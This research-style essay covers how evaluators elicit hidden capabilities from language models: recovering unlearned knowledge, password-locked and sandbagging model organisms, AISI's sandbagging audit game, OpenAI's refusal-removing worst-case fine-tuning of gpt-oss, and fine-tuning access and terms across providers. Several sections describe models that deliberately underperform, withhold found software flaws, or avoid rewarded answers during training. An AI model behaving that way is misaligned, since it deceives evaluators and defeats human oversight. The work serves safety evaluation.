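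*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. The prompt must not supply the capability, so a tester may ask a model to translate like a professional but may not paste in a dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because testers may not have tried the right prompt. Even small details of a prompt can matter, as Perez and colleagues found in 2022 when some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

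Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the tester doesn't have to search for the right prompt. It can raise the score if the model already has the ability and the tester has either correct examples to train on or a reliable way to score the model's attempts.

### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues tested this on models that had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, targeting the hazardous biology covered by WMDP. They kept eight versions from different stages of each method and added one model that another group had published, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, and six altered the model's weights or activations, including three forms of fine-tuning.

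The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning with representation rerouting, the method that scored best overall, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. The best prompting method raised this to 28%, recovering less than 5% of the lost accuracy, and the best method that altered the model raised it to 66%, recovering about 91%. A tester who had only used prompts would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about the subject.

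The fine-tuning runs were short, with at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. A single update raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. TAR was the most resistant, with an accuracy of 0.36 after the most effective attack, but the TAR models had trouble producing fluent text.

These models answered the questions incorrectly rather than refusing, so removing refusals would not have revealed what they knew. The result applies to a closed model only if that model learned the material and something then suppressed the knowledge in a similar way.

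### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues also claim, more ambitiously, that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts could achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt methods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also contributed a prompt method, which it kept secret from the authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this method on 60 of the 65.

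Write $S_P$ for the best score a tester has found by prompting, $S_P^*$ for the best score that any prompt could produce, and $S_F$ for the score after fine-tuning. The claim is then

$$S_P \le S_P^* \lesssim S_F.$$

The first inequality is true by definition, apart from random variation between runs, but the second is only a pattern in the data. If the second holds for the model that had gone through representation rerouting, the best possible prompt would score between 0.28 and 0.66, which is a wide range.

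The 65 models also provide less evidence for the pattern than 65 unrelated models would. They all came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the eight versions from each method are closely related, so the 65 are more like eight or nine cases. A smaller experiment with nine models that differed in how they handled harmful requests found a similar pattern.

Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on the untouched Llama model, raising its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75, while fine-tuning reached at most 0.71. Fine-tuning may have beaten prompting on the other models mainly because it is good at undoing suppression. If a model has no suppressed abilities, testers have less reason to treat its fine-tuned score as the best it can do.

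A ceiling on the success of prompting is also different from a forecast of it. Milder methods, such as removing some of the weights or training on unrelated text, tracked the success of prompting most closely. When the researchers added results from methods that alter the model to a statistical forecast of how well the strongest prompt attack would work, the correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

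### Models built to hide an ability

A model that sandbags might resist attempts to draw out its ability, unlike an unlearned model, which doesn't get answers wrong on purpose. Researchers have few natural cases of sandbagging to study, so they build models that hide a known ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information.

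The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. A model trained on a weaker model's examples outperformed the weaker model but often stayed well below its own hidden ability, however many examples it was trained on. The group notes that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. Outside testers face the same problem in fields where the model may know more than the people writing the examples.

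Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but it worked poorly in maths when the model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never produced a correct solution.

These models were fairly easy to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) added a second form of suppression called circuit breaking. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026), fine-tuning then unlocked the model on a coding task, but prompting did not.

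AISI and its partners made detecting sandbagging harder by turning it into a contest. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team produced five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, and a blue team had to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three honest models as underperforming. When it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

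Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that it was hidden. Training on one correct example from a test brought both sandbagging models to at least the level they reached with the password. It also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points, so the blue team couldn't tell from an increase alone which models were sandbagging.

Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing cut their refusal rates to nearly zero but didn't raise their test scores, most of which fell. Taylor and colleagues note that this kind of training had worked in earlier studies, including Hofstätter's, where the training data was often much closer to the test. A tester who removes a model's refusals, as in the experiments on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, could therefore end up with a model that answers everything but still conceals what it can do.

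Training on a different test restored performance in only one of the two models. That model had underperformed on many tests, and training it on just one restored its ability on most of them. The other underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and training it on other subjects had almost no effect on those challenges. A model that underperformed only on dangerous tasks would presumably respond like the second, so training it on harmless examples might not be enough to reveal what it can do.

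These models all imitate a problem that may look different when it arises naturally. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a password lock is easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals. Finke and colleagues have since built a model that withholds software flaws it has found. It mostly kept doing so after modest amounts of further training, but longer training undid this behaviour. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning could fail if a model recognises what the training is for and avoids giving the good answers that would be rewarded.

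### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning in this broader sense to decide whether to release gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company first removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, or 20,000 times FAR.AI's average cost per job.

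OpenAI trained a model in biology and in using a web browser. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the public model scored about 0% because it refused, while the trained version beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The trained version still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser.

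For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, the model failed every task unless it received hints. It hadn't refused any of the cybersecurity tests even before this training. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Additional methods, including supervised fine-tuning, gained at most four percentage points.

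The trained gpt-oss model scored below o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models, on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. The biology comparison used a helpful-only version of o3. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model did not reach the High threshold in either field.

Even a very well-equipped developer gained relatively little from training in the hazardous subject. That is good news for outside testers, who usually can't do such training, but the result comes from one model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. OpenAI aimed to measure the worst case, but it lists reasons why it may have missed the maximum. Its training sets were small and incomplete, its software for running the model was simple, and it didn't try further pretraining on the hazardous material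 it had filtered out.

### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

The main objection to testing models this way is that the training may teach the ability being tested. In the audit game, most of the models, including honest ones, won nearly every game of noughts and crosses after training on a single winning game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the example. Their much higher scores therefore didn't show how well they could play before training.

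The objection matters mainly when attackers can only write prompts. They can't use an ability that the tester added, so counting it overstates the risk. If attackers can fine-tune the model, an ability that takes one cheap training run to add is almost as worrying as one that was already present.

Higher accuracy can't settle the question on its own. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same score, and that training can improve both. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training data:

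$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions. If losses are measured in bits, the excess description length (EDL) is the number of extra bits it took to predict the training answers because the model hadn't finished learning.

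Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions, and its loss falls from 2 bits per answer to 0.5. If the loss reaches 0.5 after the first 10 questions, the model has absorbed at most about 15 bits (10 × 1.5). If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000, the model has absorbed about 750 bits, even though the final loss is the same. The first pattern suggests that the ability was already there but doesn't prove it, because one example can sometimes convey a simple rule, and learning the answer format also causes a quick early improvement. The paper develops the measure with mathematical arguments and toy models, so evaluators would still have to test how well it works on a frontier model.

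Three simpler controls are available. The most convincing is to train on some facts and test on others that can't be guessed from them. Deeb and Roger (2024) did this with unlearned models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* and recovered 88% of the original accuracy. The training data didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have kept them. Another control is to train on unrelated data, which Doshi and Stickland (2024) did in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, recovering almost all of the earlier performance. But a negative result from this control is weak evidence that an ability is missing, because the sandbagging model that hid only its cybersecurity skills would have failed it despite having them.

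Another control is to give the same training to a model whose knowledge is intact. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the best altering method raised the untouched Llama's accuracy only from 0.70 to 0.71, so it evidently taught the model little that was new. But some of the training used biology texts, which could have retaught the suppressed model facts that the untouched one still knew. Testing on facts the training didn't cover rules out this explanation.

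A tester can also train a weaker model in the same way and see how much it improves. Suppose the main model rises from 40% to 65% and the weaker one from 30% to 40%. About 10 of the main model's 25 points could then be ordinary learning. This estimate is rough, because a stronger model may learn more from the same training data. In the audit game, the blue team compared the suspects with a small honest Llama model. Training on one example raised that model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points, which made the team less confident that such increases indicated sandbagging.

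Fine-tuning that seems to recover a hidden ability can overshoot it. One of the sandbagging models gained about 35 points on the cybersecurity challenges after training, but only 13 when given the password. The other 22 points may be new learning, or an ability that the password didn't fully unlock. The blue team's method also chose the stage of training with the best test score, which favours lucky results. A tester can avoid this by choosing the stage on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

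Training can also make a model look worse than it is. When Finke and colleagues trained an honest model on a much weaker model's answers, the honest model's success rate at finding difficult software flaws fell from 71% to between 24% and 32%. This drop is separate from the jailbreak tax, since there were no refusals to bypass.

### What a fine-tuning customer could establish

Customers of a fine-tuning service can reproduce only some of these experiments. Three of the six methods Che and colleagues used to alter models require direct access to the model's weights or activations. Customers also can't compare a closed model with a version from before its knowledge was suppressed, and they have no password to unlock the model's full abilities.

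The audit game suggests that a tester should train on the same kind of task as the test, but a provider's scan should block those examples if the capability is dangerous. OpenAI also let gpt-oss practise with a browser and a terminal, which a customer who can only upload example answers can't do.

The controls are easier to reproduce. A customer can leave some topics out of the training data and test the model on them. If the provider offers a smaller model from the same family, as OpenAI does with GPT-4.1 mini, the customer can give it the same training for comparison. Measuring EDL would also require the service to report the losses during the first pass through the training data and on the test questions.

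What the resulting score means depends on whose abilities the tester wants to estimate:

| Result | Attacker who can only write prompts | Attacker who can also fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Best score from prompting | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| Score after fine-tuning, without controls | Rough upper estimate if knowledge was suppressed | Lower bound |
| Score after fine-tuning, on facts absent from the training data | Best estimate | Lower bound |
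| Score after intensive training by the developer, as with gpt-oss | Rough upper estimate | Best estimate |

For the second attacker, a fine-tuned score is only a lower bound, because someone with better data or more computing power might do better. For the first attacker, the "best estimate" still assumes that some prompt could reach the same knowledge. Che and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't prove it.

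None of these methods gives a strict upper bound. Counting every refusal as a success, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, gives the highest score the model could get if it stopped refusing and nothing else changed. But this method would still count a deliberately wrong answer as a failure.

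## Which closed models outsiders can fine-tune, and on what terms

Outsiders can still fine-tune some closed models in December 2026, but seldom the ones they would most like to test. OpenAI accepts fine-tuning jobs only from active customers and will stop accepting them in January. Microsoft lets customers it approves fine-tune a somewhat newer OpenAI model. Google probably has the most recent model that can be fine-tuned, but some customers have had trouble getting access.

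### What each service offers

The table lists the newest closed models that customers can fine-tune and compares each with a recent model from the same developer. The lag is the time between the two releases.

| Service | Newest tunable model | Training | Who can start a job | Recent model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Supervised | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About 17 months |
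| Microsoft Azure | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Reinforcement | Customers Microsoft approves | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About 13 months |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Supervised, preference | Azure customers generally | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About 17 months |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 3.5 Flash (by June 2026) | Supervised | Unclear, possibly by approval | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | At least 2.5 months |
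| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), last confirmed in 2025 | Supervised | Unclear | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | About 28 months |

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-5 as a private preview, for reinforcement fine-tuning only. At the end of that month, Microsoft (2026) announced "gated" general availability, in which customers get full support but still have to apply. This made a GPT-5 model tunable through Microsoft, but not through OpenAI's own service. Because only reinforcement fine-tuning is available, an approved tester would need GPT-5 to comply some of the time already.

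GPT-4.1 is the newest OpenAI model that customers can train with supervised fine-tuning on Azure. Azure also offers direct preference optimisation for that model, in which the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol among Azure's September additions, so customers could use a model about a year newer than any they could train.

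According to Brady, Microsoft released a public preview of Programmed Training in November, in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the hardware. Controlling the loop would remove several limits on what a customer can do, but this would help an evaluator only if Microsoft allowed it for closed models.

It is less clear which models Google lets outsiders fine-tune. In December 2025, Google Cloud published dataset limits for fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 models. In April 2026, a customer complained in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that no Gemini 3.x model supported it. By mid-June, Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). StreamingMeme is a news aggregator, and the "Pro" in its headline seems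 to refer to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The documentation may list models that some customers can't train. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum from the same month, a customer reported seeing only the 2.5 models in the tuning menu and asked for access to 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* refers to the cost of using tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards, which suggests that at least some customers have them. For a customer who can train only Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stable version dates from June 2025, the lag is more than 14 months.

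There is even less evidence about fine-tuning on Bedrock. In May 2026, Sawers wrote in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that Amazon still offered fine-tuning for Claude, but did not say which version. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, in 2025. Amazon may have retired it since, because Bedrock sets its own schedule for Claude models.

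Amazon also sells fine-tuning of its own Nova models, and in December 2025 it added reinforcement fine-tuning for Nova 2 Lite. Cohere withdrew its fine-tuning service in September 2025. Azure customers can use xAI's Grok 4.3, but it wasn't on Microsoft's list of tunable models in May. The only Mistral model on the list was Ministral-3B, a small model from 2024 that Microsoft classes as open-source.

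### OpenAI's wind-down

By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on OpenAI's service, according to the company's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). OpenAI closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and to inactive ones on 2 July. If it applies the 60-day activity rule continuously, an evaluator who tests models a few times a year could lose access between studies.

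OpenAI will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but most of the models have their own deadlines. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models to shut down on 23 October 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that o4-mini is no longer available. It was the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, so that method appears to have ended at OpenAI before the rest of the fine-tuning service.

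The last tunable models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their customised versions. A customer who trains a model just before the January deadline will have little more than a week to use it. That might be enough for a multiple-choice test, but not for a study that includes several copies, control experiments and expert review of written answers.

OpenAI gave three months' notice of this shutdown. Its policy requires at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, with exceptions for safety or compliance concerns. It is unclear which rule OpenAI applied. The company sometimes provides dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Unless it does so for tuned models, its service will probably have no customer-made models after mid-January, and nobody will be able to recheck a result there, even with the original data.

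In an email that Sawers quotes, OpenAI said it was winding down the service because newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, prompting was now cheaper and faster, and fewer uses required fine-tuning. It also confirmed that it wouldn't add models during the wind-down.

Customers guessed at other reasons. One, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought OpenAI might be saving money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of computing power. Safety may also have played a part, since the service had repeatedly produced models without refusals, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

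The improvement OpenAI describes leaves evaluators' need for fine-tuning largely unchanged. A company can now use a prompt to have its documents sorted in a particular format, but a model that follows instructions better may still refuse a question about pathogens. Evaluators were probably far too small a share of customers to influence the decision.

Azure partly makes up for the closure. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) said that Microsoft would let current customers keep training these two models after their retirement elsewhere. Microsoft had already promised in 2025 to keep tuned models running after their base models retired. This extended access helps people repeat old experiments, but it doesn't give them a newer model to test.

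### What the lag means for a capability test

OpenAI used to offer fine-tuning on newer models. In August 2024, it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning about three months after release, while the model was still its flagship. A tester could then have measured something close to the most capable model on sale. The current lag would be about 19 months if measured against GPT-6.2 Sol instead of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol as GPT-5's replacement by 1 December 2026.

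A model's score on a particular test can't be inferred from its age alone. Progress may be fast in cybersecurity and slow in another field, and a developer's smaller models may lag further behind its best ones in some subjects than in others. But if a newer model is better at a dangerous task, the older model's score is only a rough lower bound on the newer model's ability, even when fine-tuning has removed every refusal without reducing accuracy.

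Suppose a tester measures 40% on a tuned GPT-4.1, and the developer requires stronger safeguards at 60%. If scores on the test have risen by one percentage point a month, a model released 17 months later would score 57%, below the threshold. At one and a half points a month, it would score 65.5%, above the threshold. The tester can't tell whether the newer model would reach 60%, because estimating the rate of progress requires results from newer models, which the tester doesn't have.

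If removing refusals adds 30 points to an old model's score, a tester also can't simply add 30 points to a new model's score. OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5, so a newer model may give a vague answer where GPT-4.1 would have refused. The newer model's safety classifiers may also be different.

The lag at Google may be much shorter. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) announced the newer Flash model on 2 September, less than three months after Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared on the reported list of tunable models. But Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so a tuned Flash model is weak evidence about the company's largest models. It is still probably the most current closed model that an evaluator who can get access could test this way.

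### Comparing developers

Two developers' tuned models may score differently because one fine-tuning service offers older models, rather than because the developers' best models differ. Suppose two developers' latest models would both score 70% on a test if they never refused, and both developers have improved by two points a month. One offers fine-tuning on a model 3 months behind its latest, and the other on a model 17 months behind. Even with perfect elicitation, a tester would record 64% for the first and 36% for the second, a 28-point difference due entirely to which models the companies chose to offer.

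The tester could instead compare models of about the same age, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which came out within four months of each other in 2025. This would be a historical comparison, and Claude 3 Haiku, if included, would still be more than a year older than the rest. The comparison would also leave out developers without a fine-tuning service, and a reader might mistake the lack of a worrying result for evidence that those developers' models were safer.

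Training methods also differ. If a tester used supervised fine-tuning on Gemini and reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5, GPT-5 might score lower only because reinforcement fine-tuning hadn't removed its refusals.

Even the same method may work differently at two companies. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to a table of weights $W$ and leaves the original numbers alone:

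$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so training adjusts only $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a table with 4,096 rows, 4,096 columns and a rank $r$ of 8, that is 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the table's total of about 16.8 million.

Google lets customers choose an adapter size, which presumably corresponds to this rank. According to its December 2025 guide, the maximum is 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These limits may matter little for removing refusals, since a small change to a model is often enough. They could matter more for training a model on a difficult task, because an adapter with too few adjustable numbers may be unable to represent what the task requires.

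A more serious difference is in reasoning. Google Cloud advises customers to turn off a tuned Gemini model's thinking or set it to the lowest level, because the examples it learns from omit thinking. This is reasonable for sorting e-mails, but on hard science questions, where reasoning can add many points, the tuned model could look much less capable than the original. A tester should compare the two at the same thinking setting and also report the original's best result, to show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

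The test setup can also lower a tuned model's score. Google Cloud warns that forcing a tuned Gemini model to answer in a fixed format can reduce its quality, because training didn't apply that restriction. Microsoft warns that a tuned model may perform worse if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. A tester who gives every model the same format and system prompt, normally good practice, could therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

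Microsoft also tells customers that 10 training examples, the minimum for a job, aren't enough to noticeably influence a model's answers. But in their 2023 experiment, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with 10 examples. Microsoft's advice is about teaching a model a business task, and it is a poor guide to how easily a model loses its refusals.

Azure reports the training loss for each batch of examples and the loss on a separate validation file after each pass through the data. With a single pass and a suitable validation file, a tester could use these losses to estimate excess description length, which measures how much information a model has absorbed from its training data. The tester would have to convert average losses into totals for whole answers, and the estimate would be approximate, particularly with large batches. On a service that doesn't report these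 losses, the tester would have to rely on other controls.

Model retirements can disrupt a study under way. From 1 December 2026, Google's Gemini API sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A tester who used that API to measure the original model after that date would be comparing the tuned version with a different model. The same date may not apply to Vertex AI or to tuned versions, so testers should record the model version with every result and measure the original before training.

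Job quotas and hosting charges affect how much testing a small group can do. Google guarantees each project only one tuning job at a time by default, so a tester who wants three tuned copies of a model may have to train them one after another. Azure charges by the hour for each deployed custom model, even when nobody is using it. It removes a deployment after 15 days of inactivity but keeps the model, which the customer can deploy again.

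### What the terms forbid

A tester who can start a fine-tuning job may still be forbidden to use it to remove a model's refusals. OpenAI's 2025 terms forbade customers from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbade deliberately getting around a model's restrictions to produce harmful outputs unless the company had authorised it in advance. Google's policy on generative AI prohibited circumventing safety filters but allowed exceptions for scientific and educational purposes, at Google's discretion. A tester would have to check the current wording before relying on any of these.

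Two sets of rules can apply on a cloud service. Someone who fine-tunes Claude through Amazon Bedrock has to comply with both Amazon's terms and Anthropic's, so Amazon's permission alone might not be enough.

A rejected training file is a minor setback, but losing an account can end a project. Losing an OpenAI account has become more serious because the fine-tuning service no longer admits organisations without a history of using it, so an organisation can't open a new account and resume training.

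Researcher access programmes address part of the problem. They typically provide free or discounted use of a model, as when OpenAI gave credits to Qi and colleagues. But receiving credits for a test doesn't necessarily mean it is authorised, so researchers should still get written permission for any test that would otherwise break the rules.

### Safe-harbour proposals

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers for activities that could otherwise bring sanctions, as long as they follow certain rules. Software companies often make such promises to people who look for security flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the practice to AI, and more than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

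Under the legal part of their proposal, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under the technical part, it would protect researchers from account suspension, for example by letting universities or other trusted organisations vouch for them, or by providing a fair appeal. The group argued that existing access programmes were an inadequate substitute because they reached too few people, had too little funding and let companies decide who could study them.

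According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI responded to an early draft of their proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though the scope remained ambiguous. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers, again called for legal protection, along with a standard way to report flaws in AI systems. The repeated call suggests that the first proposal had not become general practice.

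In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from copyright law's ban on circumventing technical protections. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. If that is right, an exemption would do little for testers, because providers could still close their accounts.

The 2024 proposal would protect researchers from suspension, but automatic screening may block a fine-tuning job before they can run the test. The provider would also have to let an approved researcher's job through, keep the resulting model available and perhaps turn off classifiers for that account, which is a much larger commitment than agreeing not to punish someone for a prompt.

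### Should outsiders be able to make refusal-free models?

The main argument for letting evaluators fine-tune away a model's refusals is that developers have a stake in the results of their own safety tests. A high score can delay a release or require expensive safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities. Evaluators who can make a refusal-free version themselves don't have to accept the developer's figure or wait for an invitation. Making one also shows how much work a malicious customer would need to do, which testing a ready-made helpful-only model doesn't.

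Letting outsiders fine-tune a hosted model is less dangerous than releasing its weights, because the provider can record every request, limit the number of answers and delete the customised model when the study ends. If somebody removes the refusals from an open-weight model, the developer can't take back the copies.

Deleting a model doesn't delete the harmful answers it has already given. Someone who broke into an evaluator's account could use the refusal-free version without training anything. A broad safe harbour would also attract people who falsely claim to be researchers, and even honest evaluators may publish enough detail for others to repeat the method. A reasonable scheme would therefore need rules for storing results and reporting them privately before publication.

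These risks matter less if attackers can already use an open-weight model as capable as the tunable closed one. They would then gain little from the commercial service, where the provider can identify and stop them. Open-weight models probably match GPT-4.1 in many fields by now. GPT-4.1's age also makes it less useful to test, because the public can learn little from it about what OpenAI's current models can do.

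Both the risk and the value of the information are much greater with a frontier model. Microsoft requires approval to fine-tune GPT-5, which is a possible compromise because the company can check customers before they train anything. But this is approval to use a commercial service, and it doesn't by itself authorise an evaluator to remove refusals. For that, the evaluator would need an agreement that specifies the test, the people who may run it and the safeguards the provider will switch off.

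## Access that developers grant to outside evaluators

Before a model goes on sale, its developer can give an evaluator the helpful-only version that a fine-tuning customer has to approximate, and can switch off the classifiers. Most evaluators have had much less access. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outsiders could often only query a model, knew little about how the company had made it, and had days rather than weeks to test it.

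One paper proposes a common vocabulary for describing the access that developers grant to outside evaluators, because companies report it inconsistently. It treats depth of access, information about the model, and time separately, since more of one only partly makes up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator with only a week can make little use of a long set of internal reports.

### Three levels of access

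The paper combines these aspects into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions from during training, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, classifiers on or off | System prompt, outline of the training data, safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
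| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Tool configurations, detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to classifiers | Breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

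AL1 is black-box access, but it already covers most of what an evaluator needs to get past refusals and classifiers.

The unfiltered fine-tuning in AL2 matters most if a model is sandbagging, because a helpful-only version might still perform below its ability. In AISI's audit game, removing refusals from the sandbagging models didn't raise their scores, but training them on one correct example did.

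AL2 also includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to give each answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a multiple-choice question right. An evaluator who can only sample its answers would still have a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points after 100 attempts:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.09.$$

If the model answers without reasoning first, a single query with log-probabilities gives the 30% directly. That saves time on short answers but helps much less with long written ones.

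As far as Charnock and colleagues knew, no outside evaluator had used white-box access (AL3) to test a closed model. The evidence that this access uncovers hidden abilities comes from models whose weights researchers already had.

They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards to manage most of the remaining risk. They match it to the state of the art partly because OpenAI was already offering supervised fine-tuning on custom data in 2023. But a commercial service is a weak precedent for unfiltered fine-tuning, since the provider screens the jobs. Developers have provided log-probabilities and sampling controls without comparable screening, so the precedent for those is stronger.

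### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for those models.

The Code's wording fits the three levels only loosely. In the English text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the clause on access requires "adequate" access, which the glossary doesn't define. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The clause therefore combines items from AL1 and AL3. The text defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing a risk, whether through best practice, the state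 of the art or something more innovative, but this definition doesn't assign a level of access to each kind of model.

AL1 may also be too low a minimum. The Code requires both internal and external evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning, that reduces the risk of missing an ability or being misled by sandbagging. The elicitation must also at least match what the relevant malicious users could manage. If a malicious customer could fine-tune the model, an evaluator who could only query it would seem to fall short of this requirement, even with a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues accept that best practice may not be enough to comply, and that others may interpret the Code differently.

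The 20 business days cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. The Code gives this period as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so it is less strict than it appears in the table. A developer could argue that a simple test needed less time, or an evaluator could argue that a new method needed more.

Developers can also do without outside evaluators in some cases. One exemption covers models that are no riskier than an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions. Another applies if a developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

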